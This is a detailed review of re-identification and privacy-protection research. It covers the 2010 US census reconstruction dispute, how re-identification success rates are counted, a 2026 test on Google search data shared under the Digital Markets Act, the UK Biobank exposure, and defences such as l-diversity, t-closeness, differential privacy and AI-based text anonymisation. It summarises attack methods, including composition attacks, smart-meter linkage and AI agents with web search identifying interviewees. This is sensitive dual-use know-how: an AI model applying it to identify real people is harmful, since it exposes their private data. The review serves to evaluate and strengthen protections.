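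A simpler baseline weakened the Bureau's case more. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, looked up the most common combination of race and ethnicity in each block and assumed that everyone there had it. This was right 75% of the time, the same as the Bureau's attack, but it covered 98% of people instead of 85% and needed only their address, whereas the Bureau's attack also needed their age and sex. For 11% of people, the simple guess was almost certain to be right because everyone in their block had the same race and ethnicity.

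Jarmin and colleagues objected that swapping, and the Bureau's practice of filling in missing answers, had made blocks look more uniform than they were. But when Abowd and colleagues checked the reconstruction and the majority guess against the confidential answers, the results were close to what Francis had found. With a nearly perfect list of names, the reconstruction was right 77.9% of the time and the majority guess 76.6%, a precision improvement of about 0.06. With lists that companies sold around 2010, the reconstruction was right 41.2% of the time and the majority guess 45.9%. The critics were right that the headline figures showed almost no privacy loss.

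### People unlike their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues accept that the overall figures are close, but argue that an average over everyone hides the people at risk. They describe a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident. The majority guess is right about the nine white residents and wrong about the Asian resident. If an attacker gets the Asian resident right too, the information must have come from that person's own census form. Likewise, an attack on the construction workers that picked out the few women would expose every one of them, while raising accuracy only from 98% to 100%.

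The researchers therefore looked at the roughly 3.4 million people who met three conditions. Their race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in their block, no one else there had the same sex and age group, and their block had only one possible reconstruction. The proportional guess in the table is a random choice in which each race or ethnicity has a chance equal to its share of the block.

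| Method | Precision with a nearly perfect list of names |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 95.2% |
| Proportional guess | 20.2% |
| Majority guess | 2.5% |

The precision improvement over the proportional guess is 0.94, which is strong evidence that the tables leaked individual answers. Francis and Wagner think the Bureau's original attack showed no such leak. They accept that the new attack reveals a meaningful vulnerability, though arguably not a meaningful risk.

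In Abowd and colleagues' paper, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people and was correct for 2.3 million of them, less than 1% of the population. With the commercial lists, it was correct for 560,000 people, again with a precision of about 95%. The paper's summary can give the impression that an attacker could make the inference for all 3.4 million.

An outsider would probably not reach 95%, for two reasons. First, the researchers used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours, whereas an outsider would have to rely on the reconstructed records, some of which were in the wrong block because of swapping. Second, for the commercial lists, the researchers counted only people the list placed in the right block. Just 37% of the entries on those lists matched a census record on person, block, sex and age group, and an outsider would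 have no easy way to tell which ones.

The baseline could also be stronger. Surnames help to predict race and ethnicity, so a guesser who used them might do better than 20%. Abowd and colleagues left names out of the baseline, which they consider reasonable because the attack didn't use them to infer race either. But under Francis and Wagner's rule, the baseline should be the best available prediction. Computing the baseline properly would have meant removing one person at a time and redoing the swapping, the tables and the attack each time, which Abowd and colleagues considered impractical.

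The researchers chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, and argue that many people would worry more about other answers on the form, such as whether they were in a same-sex marriage or had adopted a child. Neighbours' answers would be a poor guide to these, so a successful attack would beat the baseline by more. But the researchers did not reconstruct those answers, so this is a prediction.

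The Bureau had meanwhile replaced swapping with differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new method to the 2010 data, the attack's precision for the same group fell to about 22%, close to the proportional guess. As Francis had found, the majority guess works as well as before on data protected this way. The Bureau intends this, because one purpose of a census is to measure the make-up of neighbourhoods.

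The two sides still disagree about what to measure. In the title of a 2024 letter, Muralidhar, Ruggles and two colleagues stated that comparing releases with and without a person's record "is not a measure of disclosure risk of respondents". Hotz and colleagues defended absolute risk in another letter that year. The Bureau's side thanked the critics in *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2024) but did not answer their arguments.

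Researchers also disagree about whether anyone has used published census data to reveal an identified person's answers outside a test. Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, write that there is no documented case of an outsider doing so. Jarmin and colleagues reply that attackers have no reason to report their successes, and that the Census Bureau investigates suspected breaches but generally doesn't confirm them publicly.

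## How often does re-identification succeed in practice?

Published success rates for re-identification range from below 0.1% to above 90%. The rate depends on how well the publisher protected the data, what the attacker already knew, how much effort the attack took, whether anyone checked the matches and which denominator the researchers used.

### One search, four success rates

Culnane and colleagues ran 43 searches for well-known people in a sample of Australian medical bills and found seven unique matches. They think three or four of these are right. The success rate could therefore be reported as three or four out of 43 searches, or as three or four out of seven matches.

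| Counted among | Number | Share correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the release | 2.9 million | About 0.0001% |
| People they searched for | 43 | About 8% |
| Matches they found | 7 | About 50% |
| People they searched for who were in the sample | Probably about 4 | Most or all |

The very low first rate doesn't show that the release is safe, because almost none of those 2.9 million people were searched for. The last rate matters most to a public figure whose bills are in the sample, but it is also the least certain, because the 4 is an estimate, calculated as a tenth of 43.

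Nobody confirmed the seven matches, so the researchers had to estimate how many were right. One of them, Vanessa Teague, searched for herself. The sample had 17,310 women with her birth year, and 59 of them had children in the same two years as she did. None matched her children's exact birth dates, even allowing for the department's two-week shift in the dates, so she wasn't in the sample and the search was right to find no match. This suggests that a match on several childbirths is rarely a coincidence.

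Four of the seven matches relied on a single operation, which is weaker evidence. The researchers calculated that the chance of a mistake in these four could be as high as 50%, 67%, 80% and 90%. They had earlier matched a senator who had been diagnosed with tuberculosis to the only man in the sample of the right age who had been tested for it at the right time. They were fairly confident of the match because the disease is so rare in Australia, but national billing figures then showed four such tests in that state, age group and period, and the match turned out to be false.

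### What the attacker starts with

d'Entremont and colleagues summarise a test commissioned by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in which researchers tried to find the records of 50 people in each of two surveys, knowing that these people had taken part. In the Labour Force Survey, the researchers matched 12% of their targets to the right record using free public information, and 24% after buying commercial data. In the Living Costs and Food Survey, they had only addresses to work with and matched one person, or 2%. When they could also use a code for the small area where each household lived, they matched 14 people, or 28%.

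Acquaintances start with far more information about a person than strangers do. In a later ONS test, 30 staff members tried to identify people in the results of the 2021 census. They made 81 claims, 59 of them about family or friends. Of the 81 claims, 40 (49%) were correct. This can't be compared with the 28%, which is a share of people, not claims.

Simulated attacks produce the highest re-identification rates, such as 99% for Netflix records, because the researchers take the attacker's clues from the target's own record.

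The effort put into re-identification varies as widely as the attacker's knowledge. The researchers in the first ONS test spent about three hours searching the web for each target, and up to five more hours on the most visible ones. In 2020, Branson and colleagues tested an anonymised clinical trial report and spent 170 hours on 500 patients, or about 20 minutes each. They found six suspected matches but had little confidence in any of them.

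### What the reviews of published attacks found

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) is the most cited evidence that properly protected data are safe. The review screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 in which somebody had actually re-identified people, six of them using health data. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records overall and 34% for health data, with very wide 95% confidence intervals of 5–48% and 0–74%.

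Eleven of the 14 studies gave a denominator, and the average comes from those. Each study's weight was

1 / (variance between studies + sampling variance of the study).

The rates differed so much between studies that all eleven counted about equally in the average. A court case in which an expert identified 18 of 20 people in a cancer registry therefore counted about as much as an attack on 4.4 million records. Dividing the total matches by the total records instead gives a rate of about 0.2%. Neither figure is a good estimate of risk. Sweeney, for instance, looked for one man in the Massachusetts insurance data and found him, but the review counts this as one success in 135,000.

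Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that had been de-identified to a recognised standard. In one, researchers compared a sample of UK census records with a household survey, and the ONS confirmed eight matches. The other used US health records prepared under the Safe Harbor rule, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of information, including names, full dates and most of the ZIP code. The attackers correctly re-identified 2 of 15,000 people, or 0.013%.

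The other twelve attacks show that poorly protected data are often easy to re-identify, but they can't show that standard protection fails. Two attacks are also far too few to show that it works, and El Emam and colleagues themselves call the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification methods. Even so, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a paper on doctors' notes, still relies on the 0.013% figure as the only such result for health data.

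The published attacks are also unrepresentative. Researchers have little reason to try an attack they expect to fail, and journal editors may find failures dull. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a 10% success rate would be enough to lower the average success rate significantly. But attackers with bad motives keep quiet about their successes. The review mentions an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry.

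Successful attacks outside research sometimes become public, usually because the attacker is a journalist. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of drug reactions and matched one record to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman. The broadcaster contacted her family and used her death in a story about the drug.

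The reviewers had an interest in the answer too. A later *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) repeated that all four did paid consulting on de-identification, and added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics. El Emam also took part in the clinical report test and the Google test described below, so much of the evidence for low rates comes from one researcher and his colleagues. That is a reason for other teams to repeat the tests, but it doesn't make the results wrong, especially where somebody else checked the matches.

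A newer survey, *De-Anonymization of Health Data* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025), hasn't settled the question. It found 1,170 papers and kept 17 that reported measured results on health data, including medical records, genomes, brain scans, heart traces and data from wearable devices. The 17 papers use different assumptions about the attacker, so their success rates are hard to compare. The results are also hard to reproduce, because only five papers shared their code, one of them through a broken link, and two more research teams provided theirs when asked. The survey included only published papers, so any bias towards publishing successes would affect its findings too.

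### Matching genomes to faces

Some published studies report failures. Earlier studies had matched genomes to detailed three-dimensional scans of people's faces, which raised the fear that anyone could do the same with photographs from the web. In *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images*, Venkatesaramani, Malin and Vorobeychik (2021) tested this on 126 people who had published their genetic data on the website OpenSNP and whose photographs the researchers could find online.

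Their program estimated each person's sex, hair colour, eye colour and skin colour from the photograph. It then scored every genome by how likely it made those four traits:

score = log P(sex | genome) + log P(hair | genome) + log P(eyes | genome) + log P(skin | genome).

The genome with the highest score was the proposed match. In groups of about ten people, at most 25% of these matches were right, compared with 10% by chance. In groups of more than 100, almost none were, even when the program used the person's true traits instead of its own estimates.

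The four traits don't provide enough information to single out one person among 126, which takes about 7 bits. Sex provides one bit, and the three colours add only a few more, partly because they tend to go together. A real attacker would do even worse, because everyone in the test was known to have a genome in the dataset.

Venkatesaramani and colleagues conclude that the average risk is much lower than the earlier studies suggested. They still identified some people, and an attacker who can narrow the candidates to a handful by other means has a real chance of identifying someone. Their result also applies only to faces. Aguelal and Palmieri list other attacks on genomic data, some of which use public genealogy databases.

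### From AOL's searches to Google's

Search logs are the best case for seeing how protection affects re-identification, because an attack has been carried out on almost unprotected logs and a large test on heavily protected ones.

In 2006, AOL released users' searches exactly as they had typed them. One woman's searches included the name of her town and her own name. Reporters from The New York Times worked out who she was, and she confirmed it. El Emam and colleagues record this as one success among 657,000 users, but the reporters needed only one person for their story, so nobody knows how many they could have identified.

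Google's data are part of a current dispute. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, obliges Google's parent company Alphabet to share search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, after anonymising the data about the people who made the searches. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must do this:

- Alphabet removes account, device and network identifiers, and keeps the day of each search but not the time.
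- It drops any search containing a name, word or other item that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for in the previous 13 months, and the longest 5% of searches in each language.
- It gives the searcher's location only as a region, and shares a record only if at least 1,000 signed-in users had the same region, language and type of device that day.
- It links at most three related searches by the same person.

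The last rule is the biggest difference from AOL's release, in which code numbers let an attacker combine clues from all of a user's searches. Rivals must also keep the data separate from their other data, promise not to identify anyone and let auditors check. The first deliveries could come in early 2027, according to *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026).

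### The test on 98,501 people

In October and November 2026, d'Entremont and colleagues spent three weeks trying to identify people in six months of this data from six countries. They started with the names of speakers and participants, which AI systems collected from the programmes of conferences, sports events and festivals. The systems built a profile of each person with details such as employer, home town, languages and the dates of the event. The team then retrieved searches that fitted the profile from those made in the host region that week, and Google's Gemini model proposed matches.

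A traveller can stand out in search data. If someone in Barcelona searches in Polish for the opening hours of a library in a small Polish town, and only one speaker at a conference in Barcelona that week comes from that town, the search may well be that speaker's, though it could also be a tourist's.

The team suspected matches for 1,972 of the 98,501 people. Google staff compared these matches with the names on the accounts that had made the searches.

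| Result of the check | People | Share of all targets |
|---|---|---|
| At least one search correctly matched | 93 | 0.094% |
| Wrong | 1,118 | 1.1% |
| Unclear, for example because the user was not signed in | 761 | 0.8% |

If the team had counted its suspected matches as successes, its reported success rate would have been 2.0%, about 21 times too high. If the unclear cases were correct as often as the others, there would be about 58 more correct matches, and the rate would be 0.15%.

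The work took 283 hours, or three hours per correct match. At average EU labour costs, that is about €105 per match, not counting the cost of Gemini or Google's staff time. d'Entremont and colleagues think this is too little to deter an attacker. But an attacker without access to Google's accounts would get one correct name mixed in with about 20 that are wrong or impossible to check. The correct matches also revealed little, because at least half involved a single group of up to three searches. In the AOL case, reporters could read a woman's whole search history.

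Automation found more people but made the matches less accurate. When the team submitted Gemini's suggestions without reviewing them, it identified 0.122% of targets, and 5.2% of the matches with a clear or partly clear result were right. With a final human review, the figures were 0.045% and 11.3%. The targets differed between the two cases, so review may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the 0.47% threshold comes from

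Is 0.094% low enough? Before the test, d'Entremont and colleagues had set a limit of 0.47%. They derived it in four steps.

They started from 5%, the strictest limit on re-identification risk that they found in existing standards for sensitive data that are not public. Next, they allowed for the fact that a test misses some people whom the data expose. They assumed that a match relies on two facts, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, so both are right about 90% of the time. An earlier review had found that only 23% of suspected matches could be verified. The limit therefore became

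0.05 × 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 1%.

The third step takes account of the rules that rivals must follow. The researchers assumed a 30% chance that a recipient attacks the data on purpose and a 12.6% chance that the data leak, a figure based on breaches in US health care. If V is the share of people whom an attack would identify, the risk stays within the limit as long as

1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01,

which gives V = 2.35%. Finally, they assumed that five teams attack independently, and a simulation put each team's share at about a fifth of that, or 0.47%.

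The third step is the easiest to dispute, because it more than doubles the limit by assuming that most recipients will obey the rules. But the measured rate would be below the limit even without this step. If all five teams were certain to attack, the limit for each would be about 0.2%, twice the measured rate. It would take about 25 such teams to exceed the researchers' own limit. The initial 5% is a convention, and a rate below the limit can still affect many people, since 0.47% of a million targets is 4,700.

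Only the district of Mechelen in Belgium exceeded the 0.47% limit. Its rate was 0.671%, or one correct match among 149 people. In any region with fewer than about 210 targets, a single match puts the rate above the limit. If the true rate in Mechelen were the same as everywhere else, there would still be a 13% chance of at least one match there, and the researchers reported on more than 20 regions. The match is therefore weak evidence of a local problem, just as the absence of matches in a small region is weak evidence of safety.

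### What the testers did not try

The biggest untested assumption is that Alphabet's software finds enough of the names, addresses and numbers that people type into searches. Alphabet has to find them so that it can drop the rare ones, and no software finds them all. d'Entremont and colleagues calculated that the software would need to catch at least 88% of them, or 97.6% under stricter assumptions, but they didn't know how many it catches and didn't look for names that had slipped through. They also didn't test whether someone could get a rare name past the filter by searching for it from more than 50 accounts.

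For ethical reasons, the team left out attacks by friends and relatives, who made most of the claims in the ONS census test. It had no access to a rival search engine's logs, which could be a much better source of clues than conference programmes. It made only a small attempt to start from unusual searches and find the person behind them. That produced two suspected matches, too few for Google to check under the rules of the test. However, the targets had more information about themselves online than most people, which should have made them easier to find.

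The test measured only re-identification, not what someone could infer from the data about a person without finding that person's searches. It also didn't cover people who appear in other people's searches, such as a neighbour whose name someone looks up together with an illness. The Commission's rules don't require Alphabet to anonymise data about these people.

Alphabet paid for the study, supplied the data and checked the matches, but d'Entremont and colleagues write that it had no part in designing the study or interpreting the results. The main finding doesn't suit Alphabet's public position. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is appealing against the decision because it would have to share searches "without sufficient anonymization". *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026)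 describes Google's failed attempt to get much stricter filtering.

Alphabet had also run its own test, on one week of Irish data prepared under the Commission's weaker draft rules of April 2026. It reported that its engineers and outside experts had identified several people in under two hours. The Commission questioned how realistic the test was, but tightened several rules in response, including raising the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used differently protected data and one of them reported no rate.

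Other assessments are mixed. Talus (2026), writing to the Commission as chair of the EDPB, warned that the draft measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. The EDPB's comments also called the data on users' clicks highly unique, and a lawyer quoted by Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, thinks these comments conflict with the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation. The testers' paper calls the risk of re-identification insignificant, while a press release from Woodway Assurance (2026), where several of them work, is headlined with the finding that the measures "need to be updated". The paper supports both statements, because it finds a low rate of re-identification but also gaps in the protection against inference and in the protection of people named in searches.

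### The UK Biobank records

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers and shares it with researchers without names. In March 2026 The Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally put some of this data online dozens of times. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. A reporter found one consenting volunteer's diagnoses in the data using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

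UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants there was no evidence of any of them "being unwillingly identified". That could be true, since this volunteer had helped the reporter. d'Entremont and colleagues make a similar point, and add that attacks that need each person's help are hard to scale up.

The help was less important than this suggests, though, because a colleague or relative may well know when someone was born and had a major operation. Culnane and colleagues found similar details about public figures in the news. Suppose the 400,000 people's births are spread evenly over 30 years. Then about 1,100 of them share any given month of birth, and if one in a thousand had a certain operation at a particular time, knowing both details would narrow the group to about one person. An attacker doesn't need to know much about someone to find the rest of their record, but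 the campaign group medConfidential goes too far in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) when it argues that knowing anything at all is enough. The single case doesn't show how many of the volunteers an attacker could find.

*UK Biobank data breach exposes half a million records* (Salmon, 2026) reports that in April someone offered information on about 500,000 participants for sale online in China. In November, Caixin reported that UK Biobank would reopen access in stages and check researchers and their institutions more thoroughly.

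### The main studies compared

The table lists the main results from the lowest re-identification rate to the highest, followed by two cases without a meaningful rate. The lowest rates come mostly from attempts to identify many people in protected data or in data that contain little information about most of them. Most of the highest rates come from small or hand-picked groups, or from attackers who had clues taken from the target's own record.

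| Study | Data | What the attacker used | Counted among | Rate | Matches checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health department test, in El Emam and colleagues | Health records under Safe Harbor | Not stated in the review | 15,000 people | 0.013% | Yes |
| d'Entremont and colleagues | Google searches under the EU rules | Public profiles of event participants | 98,501 people | 0.094% | Yes, by Google |
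| Branson and colleagues | Anonymised clinical trial report | Social media, death records | 500 patients | 1.2% suspected | No |
| Wen and Li | Anthropic's interviews | AI agents with web search | 1,250 interviews | 3.4% | By the researchers only |
| Narayanan and Shmatikov | Netflix ratings | Public film ratings | About 50 people | 4% | No |
| Krumm | GPS tracks from cars | Online address directory | 172 drivers | 5% | Yes |
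| Culnane and colleagues | Australian medical bills, dates shifted | News stories, Wikipedia | 43 people | About 8% | No, estimated |
| Sweeney and colleagues | Personal Genome Project profiles | Voter lists | 579 profiles | At least 21% | Yes |
| ONS survey test | Labour Force Survey | Web searches, commercial data | 50 people | 24% | Yes |
| Ko and colleagues | AOL searches, chosen for their clues | AI agent with web search | 40 histories | 25% | Public evidence only |
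| Venkatesaramani and colleagues | Published genomes | Face photographs | Groups of about 10 | Up to 25%; almost none above 100 people | Yes |
| ONS census test | Results of the 2021 census | Mostly knowledge of family and friends | 81 claims | 49% | Yes |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News accounts linked to LinkedIn | AI agent with web search | 338 users | 67% | Yes |
| Illinois court case, in El Emam and colleagues | Cancer type, ZIP code, date of diagnosis | Sealed by the court | 20 people | 90% | Yes |
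| Narayanan and Shmatikov, simulation | Netflix ratings | Eight ratings from the record itself, two possibly wrong | Sampled subscribers | 99% | Yes |
| New York Times reporters | AOL searches | The searches, including her name and town | No meaningful total | One person | Yes, by her |
| The Guardian | UK Biobank diagnoses | Birth month and operation, from the volunteer | One volunteer | One person | With the volunteer's help |

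## Which protections work against inference, and what do they cost?

Most protections limit only one or two of re-identification, attribute inference and membership inference, and nearly all make the data less useful. A low re-identification rate, such as the one in the Google test, doesn't show that a protection also stops attribute or membership inference.

### Grouping and blurring

k-anonymity makes re-identification harder, but an attacker can still read off a diagnosis that a whole group shares. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness are repairs for this problem, so they limit attribute inference. Neither limits membership inference, because an employer can still count the records in a table.

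Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, use a version of ℓ-diversity that measures the variety in each group by entropy. If p(s) is the share of a group with diagnosis s, the group passes when

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ.

A group split evenly among ℓ diagnoses barely meets the requirement. A group of four people, two with viral infections, one with heart disease and one with AIDS, reaches only ℓ = 2.8 rather than 3, because viral infection is more common in the group than the other two diagnoses.

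A group can contain several diagnoses and still reveal sensitive information about its members. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have HIV, but in one group half have HIV and half have flu. The group satisfies ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 2, yet anyone who knows that a neighbour is in it would put the neighbour's chance of having HIV at 50% rather than 1%. t-closeness limits this by requiring the mix of diagnoses in each group to differ from the mix in the whole table by at most t.

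These repairs need much larger groups. In a census dataset that Ganta and colleagues grouped with k = 10, the average group had 45 people. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ = 5 raised this to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to about 1,300. To form groups that large, a publisher has to make ages and places very vague. t-closeness also limits research, however well the groups are chosen. If every group has nearly the same mix of diagnoses as everyone else, researchers can learn little from the table about how illness varies with age or place, which is usually what they want to know.

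### Combining two safe releases

Ganta and colleagues describe two hospitals in one city that each publish a grouped table of patient records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, where she lives and that she visited both hospitals. Her details match four records in the first table, which list AIDS, heart disease and viral infections. They match six in the second, which list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both sets of records, so the employer learns her diagnosis, although either table alone would have left several possibilities.

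To see how often this happens, the researchers drew two overlapping samples from each of two census datasets, with 5,000 people in both samples, and grouped each sample separately. They used occupation in place of diagnosis. With k = 5, comparing the two lists revealed the occupation of about 12% of the people in both samples in one dataset and about 60% in the other. The first dataset had only 14 occupations, so two lists usually had several in common. The second had 247, which is closer to the number of diagnoses a hospital records. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness reduced the leak but didn't stop it, because two varied lists can still have only one entry in common.

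The attack requires that the employer can find the right group in each table and that Alice's diagnosis is the same in both. Someone who goes to one hospital with a broken arm and to the other with pneumonia would probably be safe. The percentages also include anyone whose group had only one occupation to begin with. But neither hospital can rule out the attack, since neither controls what the other publishes.

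### New codes every week

A smart meter logs a home's electricity use every hour or half hour, which can show when people wake up, go out and go to bed. Companies that share these readings often give each household a new code every week or two to limit re-identification, but a single week's readings still reveal just as much.

Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024), in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning*, tested whether giving each household a new code every week prevents re-identification, using hourly readings from 5,139 households. They trained a neural network much like the one that recognised phone subscribers by their calls. Given one week of electricity readings, the attack found the same household in the previous week 54.5% of the time, or 73.4% with gas readings as well. The best earlier method succeeded 14.7% of the time.

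The network did almost as well on households that were not in its training data (52.2%), so an attacker could train it on someone else's data. Among 67,309 households, it was still right 29.2% of the time. However, every household was present in both weeks, which made the attacker's task easier.

An attacker who wants a whole month has to link four weeks, which takes three correct matches in a row:

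0.545³ ≈ 16%.

The same calculation for the earlier method gives 0.3%. A month is a useful length because household bills often state monthly consumption, and an exact monthly total is nearly always unique to one home. The calculation assumes that the three matches are independent, but households with regular habits are probably easy to match every time, so the true share of complete months is likely to be above 16%.

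Changing the codes also hinders honest users, because an analyst can't compare a home before and after a price change if its code changes in between. Changing codes daily would hide more, but it would also break up the weekly routine that many studies need.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a release, whatever else an attacker knows. The publisher adds random noise, so the same data could produce many different outputs. A method A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

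Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

A publisher can protect a count by adding a random error x with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. The average size of the error is 1/ε. At ε = 1, a clinic with four depressed patients might publish a 3 or a 5. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which makes the figure useless for a clinic with ten patients but hardly matters for a country.

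The definition also limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has depression, so the odds are 1 to 9. At ε = 1, the employee's own record can multiply these odds by at most e, or about 2.72. That gives odds of 0.30 to 1, or a probability of about 23%. For any starting suspicion p, a formula in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives the highest possible suspicion afterwards, which for a change in one record is

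1 / (1 + e^(−ε) × (1 − p) / p).

| ε | A 10% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23.2% |
| 2 | 45.1% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 99.96% |

The 10% must be the employer's belief after learning everything that other people's records reveal. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) therefore assumes a very strong attacker, who has nothing left to learn from other people's data. A weaker attacker may learn from the release that depression is common in the employee's line of work, and their suspicion may then rise well above the limit in the table. This increase would have happened even without the employee's record.

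Differential privacy also handles combined releases far better than grouping, where two tables could be enough to make Alice's employer certain. Differential privacy limits what combined releases reveal because the values of ε add up. If two hospitals each publish statistics about the same patient at ε = 1, the total is 2, and a 10% suspicion can rise to at most 45%.

Differential privacy limits all three kinds of disclosure, but only to the extent that the disclosure depends on the person's own record. It barely changes conclusions about groups, whatever the value of ε. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 smokers in a study have cancer. At ε = 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about 10, so the estimated risk would move from 15% to perhaps 15.1%. A smaller ε would add more noise, but a larger study would offset it.

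### What a large ε promises

The best-known use of differential privacy, in the 2020 U.S. census, has a very large ε. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the tables used to redraw electoral districts have a total ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 is for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing.

With ε = 17.14, the odds can grow by a factor of e^17.14, or about 28 million. Even a one-in-a-million suspicion could rise to about 97%, so a limit this high rules out almost nothing. These figures are rough because the Bureau used a relaxed version of differential privacy that allows exceptions with a very small probability.

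The Bureau chose an ε of 19.61 because data users wanted accuracy. A test version published in April 2021 had an ε of 12.2, and users complained about errors in the figures for tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity. Raising ε reduced the noise but loosened the limit on the odds by a factor of about 1,650. The Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect figures for single blocks because those would have defeated the protection. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, one of the Bureau's accuracy targets was to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group right to within 5 percentage points at least 95% of the time, in any area with 500 or more people.

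The noise added to protect privacy can badly distort data for small places. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a block with only one home, where the published data included nine people who didn't exist. Blocks this small are the worst case, because the noise is largest there relative to the population and mostly cancels out over larger areas.

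ε is only an upper limit on leakage, so a large value doesn't prove that the data leak. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the protection at such high values "is harder to know". The best evidence of protection is that the new method largely defeated the Bureau's own attack on the 2010 data, but that is only one attack. With a small ε, the Bureau could have promised some protection against attacks nobody has tried yet.

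Choosing ε remains difficult. Its values have no intuitive meaning as a risk, which is partly why *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derives limits on how far a release can change an attacker's belief that a particular person is in the data.

The US debate has since moved from how much noise to add to whether to add any. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect privacy. An agency that can't add noise has to merge categories or withhold tables instead. Census officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.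 The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, warns that health researchers could lose figures they rely on.

### Masking, rewriting and false details in text

Interviews, chats and medical letters have no columns to blur, so the usual protection is software that finds and masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their artificial interviews based on real people, each of which at least one of 12 AI setups had already identified. They then tried stronger methods on the same interviews.

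| Protection | Characters changed | Interviews identified, average of 12 setups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that past attacks had used | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one setup still identified 85.3% of the interviews, and the best single model, Kimi K3, identified the same share alone. This figure depends on the sample, which contains only interviews that were identifiable to begin with. Masking fails because the clues are mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and the years it lasted.

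False details worked better per character changed, and they kept every setup from naming the right person in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated a detail that contradicted the rest as a transcription error and still named the right person. This method also has the most awkward drawback, because a researcher who studies the interviews can't tell which facts are false.

Another approach is to rewrite the text against a simulated attacker. One language model guesses facts about the writer and another rewrites the passages that revealed them, repeating until the guesses fail. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extends this approach with a system called AURA. An agent with web search first looks for any details, however unusual, that could identify the writer. AURA then masks those passages, generates several replacements for them and keeps the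 version that reveals least.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three models with web search then attacked the protected versions. To measure how useful these versions still were, the researchers listed 4,758 pairs, each combining a fact about the interviewee with something they had said, and checked how many a reader could still recover.

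| Protection | Identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA with clues chosen for each person | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
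| The same, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA beat the earlier rewriting method on both measures but still lost about a quarter of the useful content. Its protection has no mathematical guarantee. Even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and a stronger model might find more.

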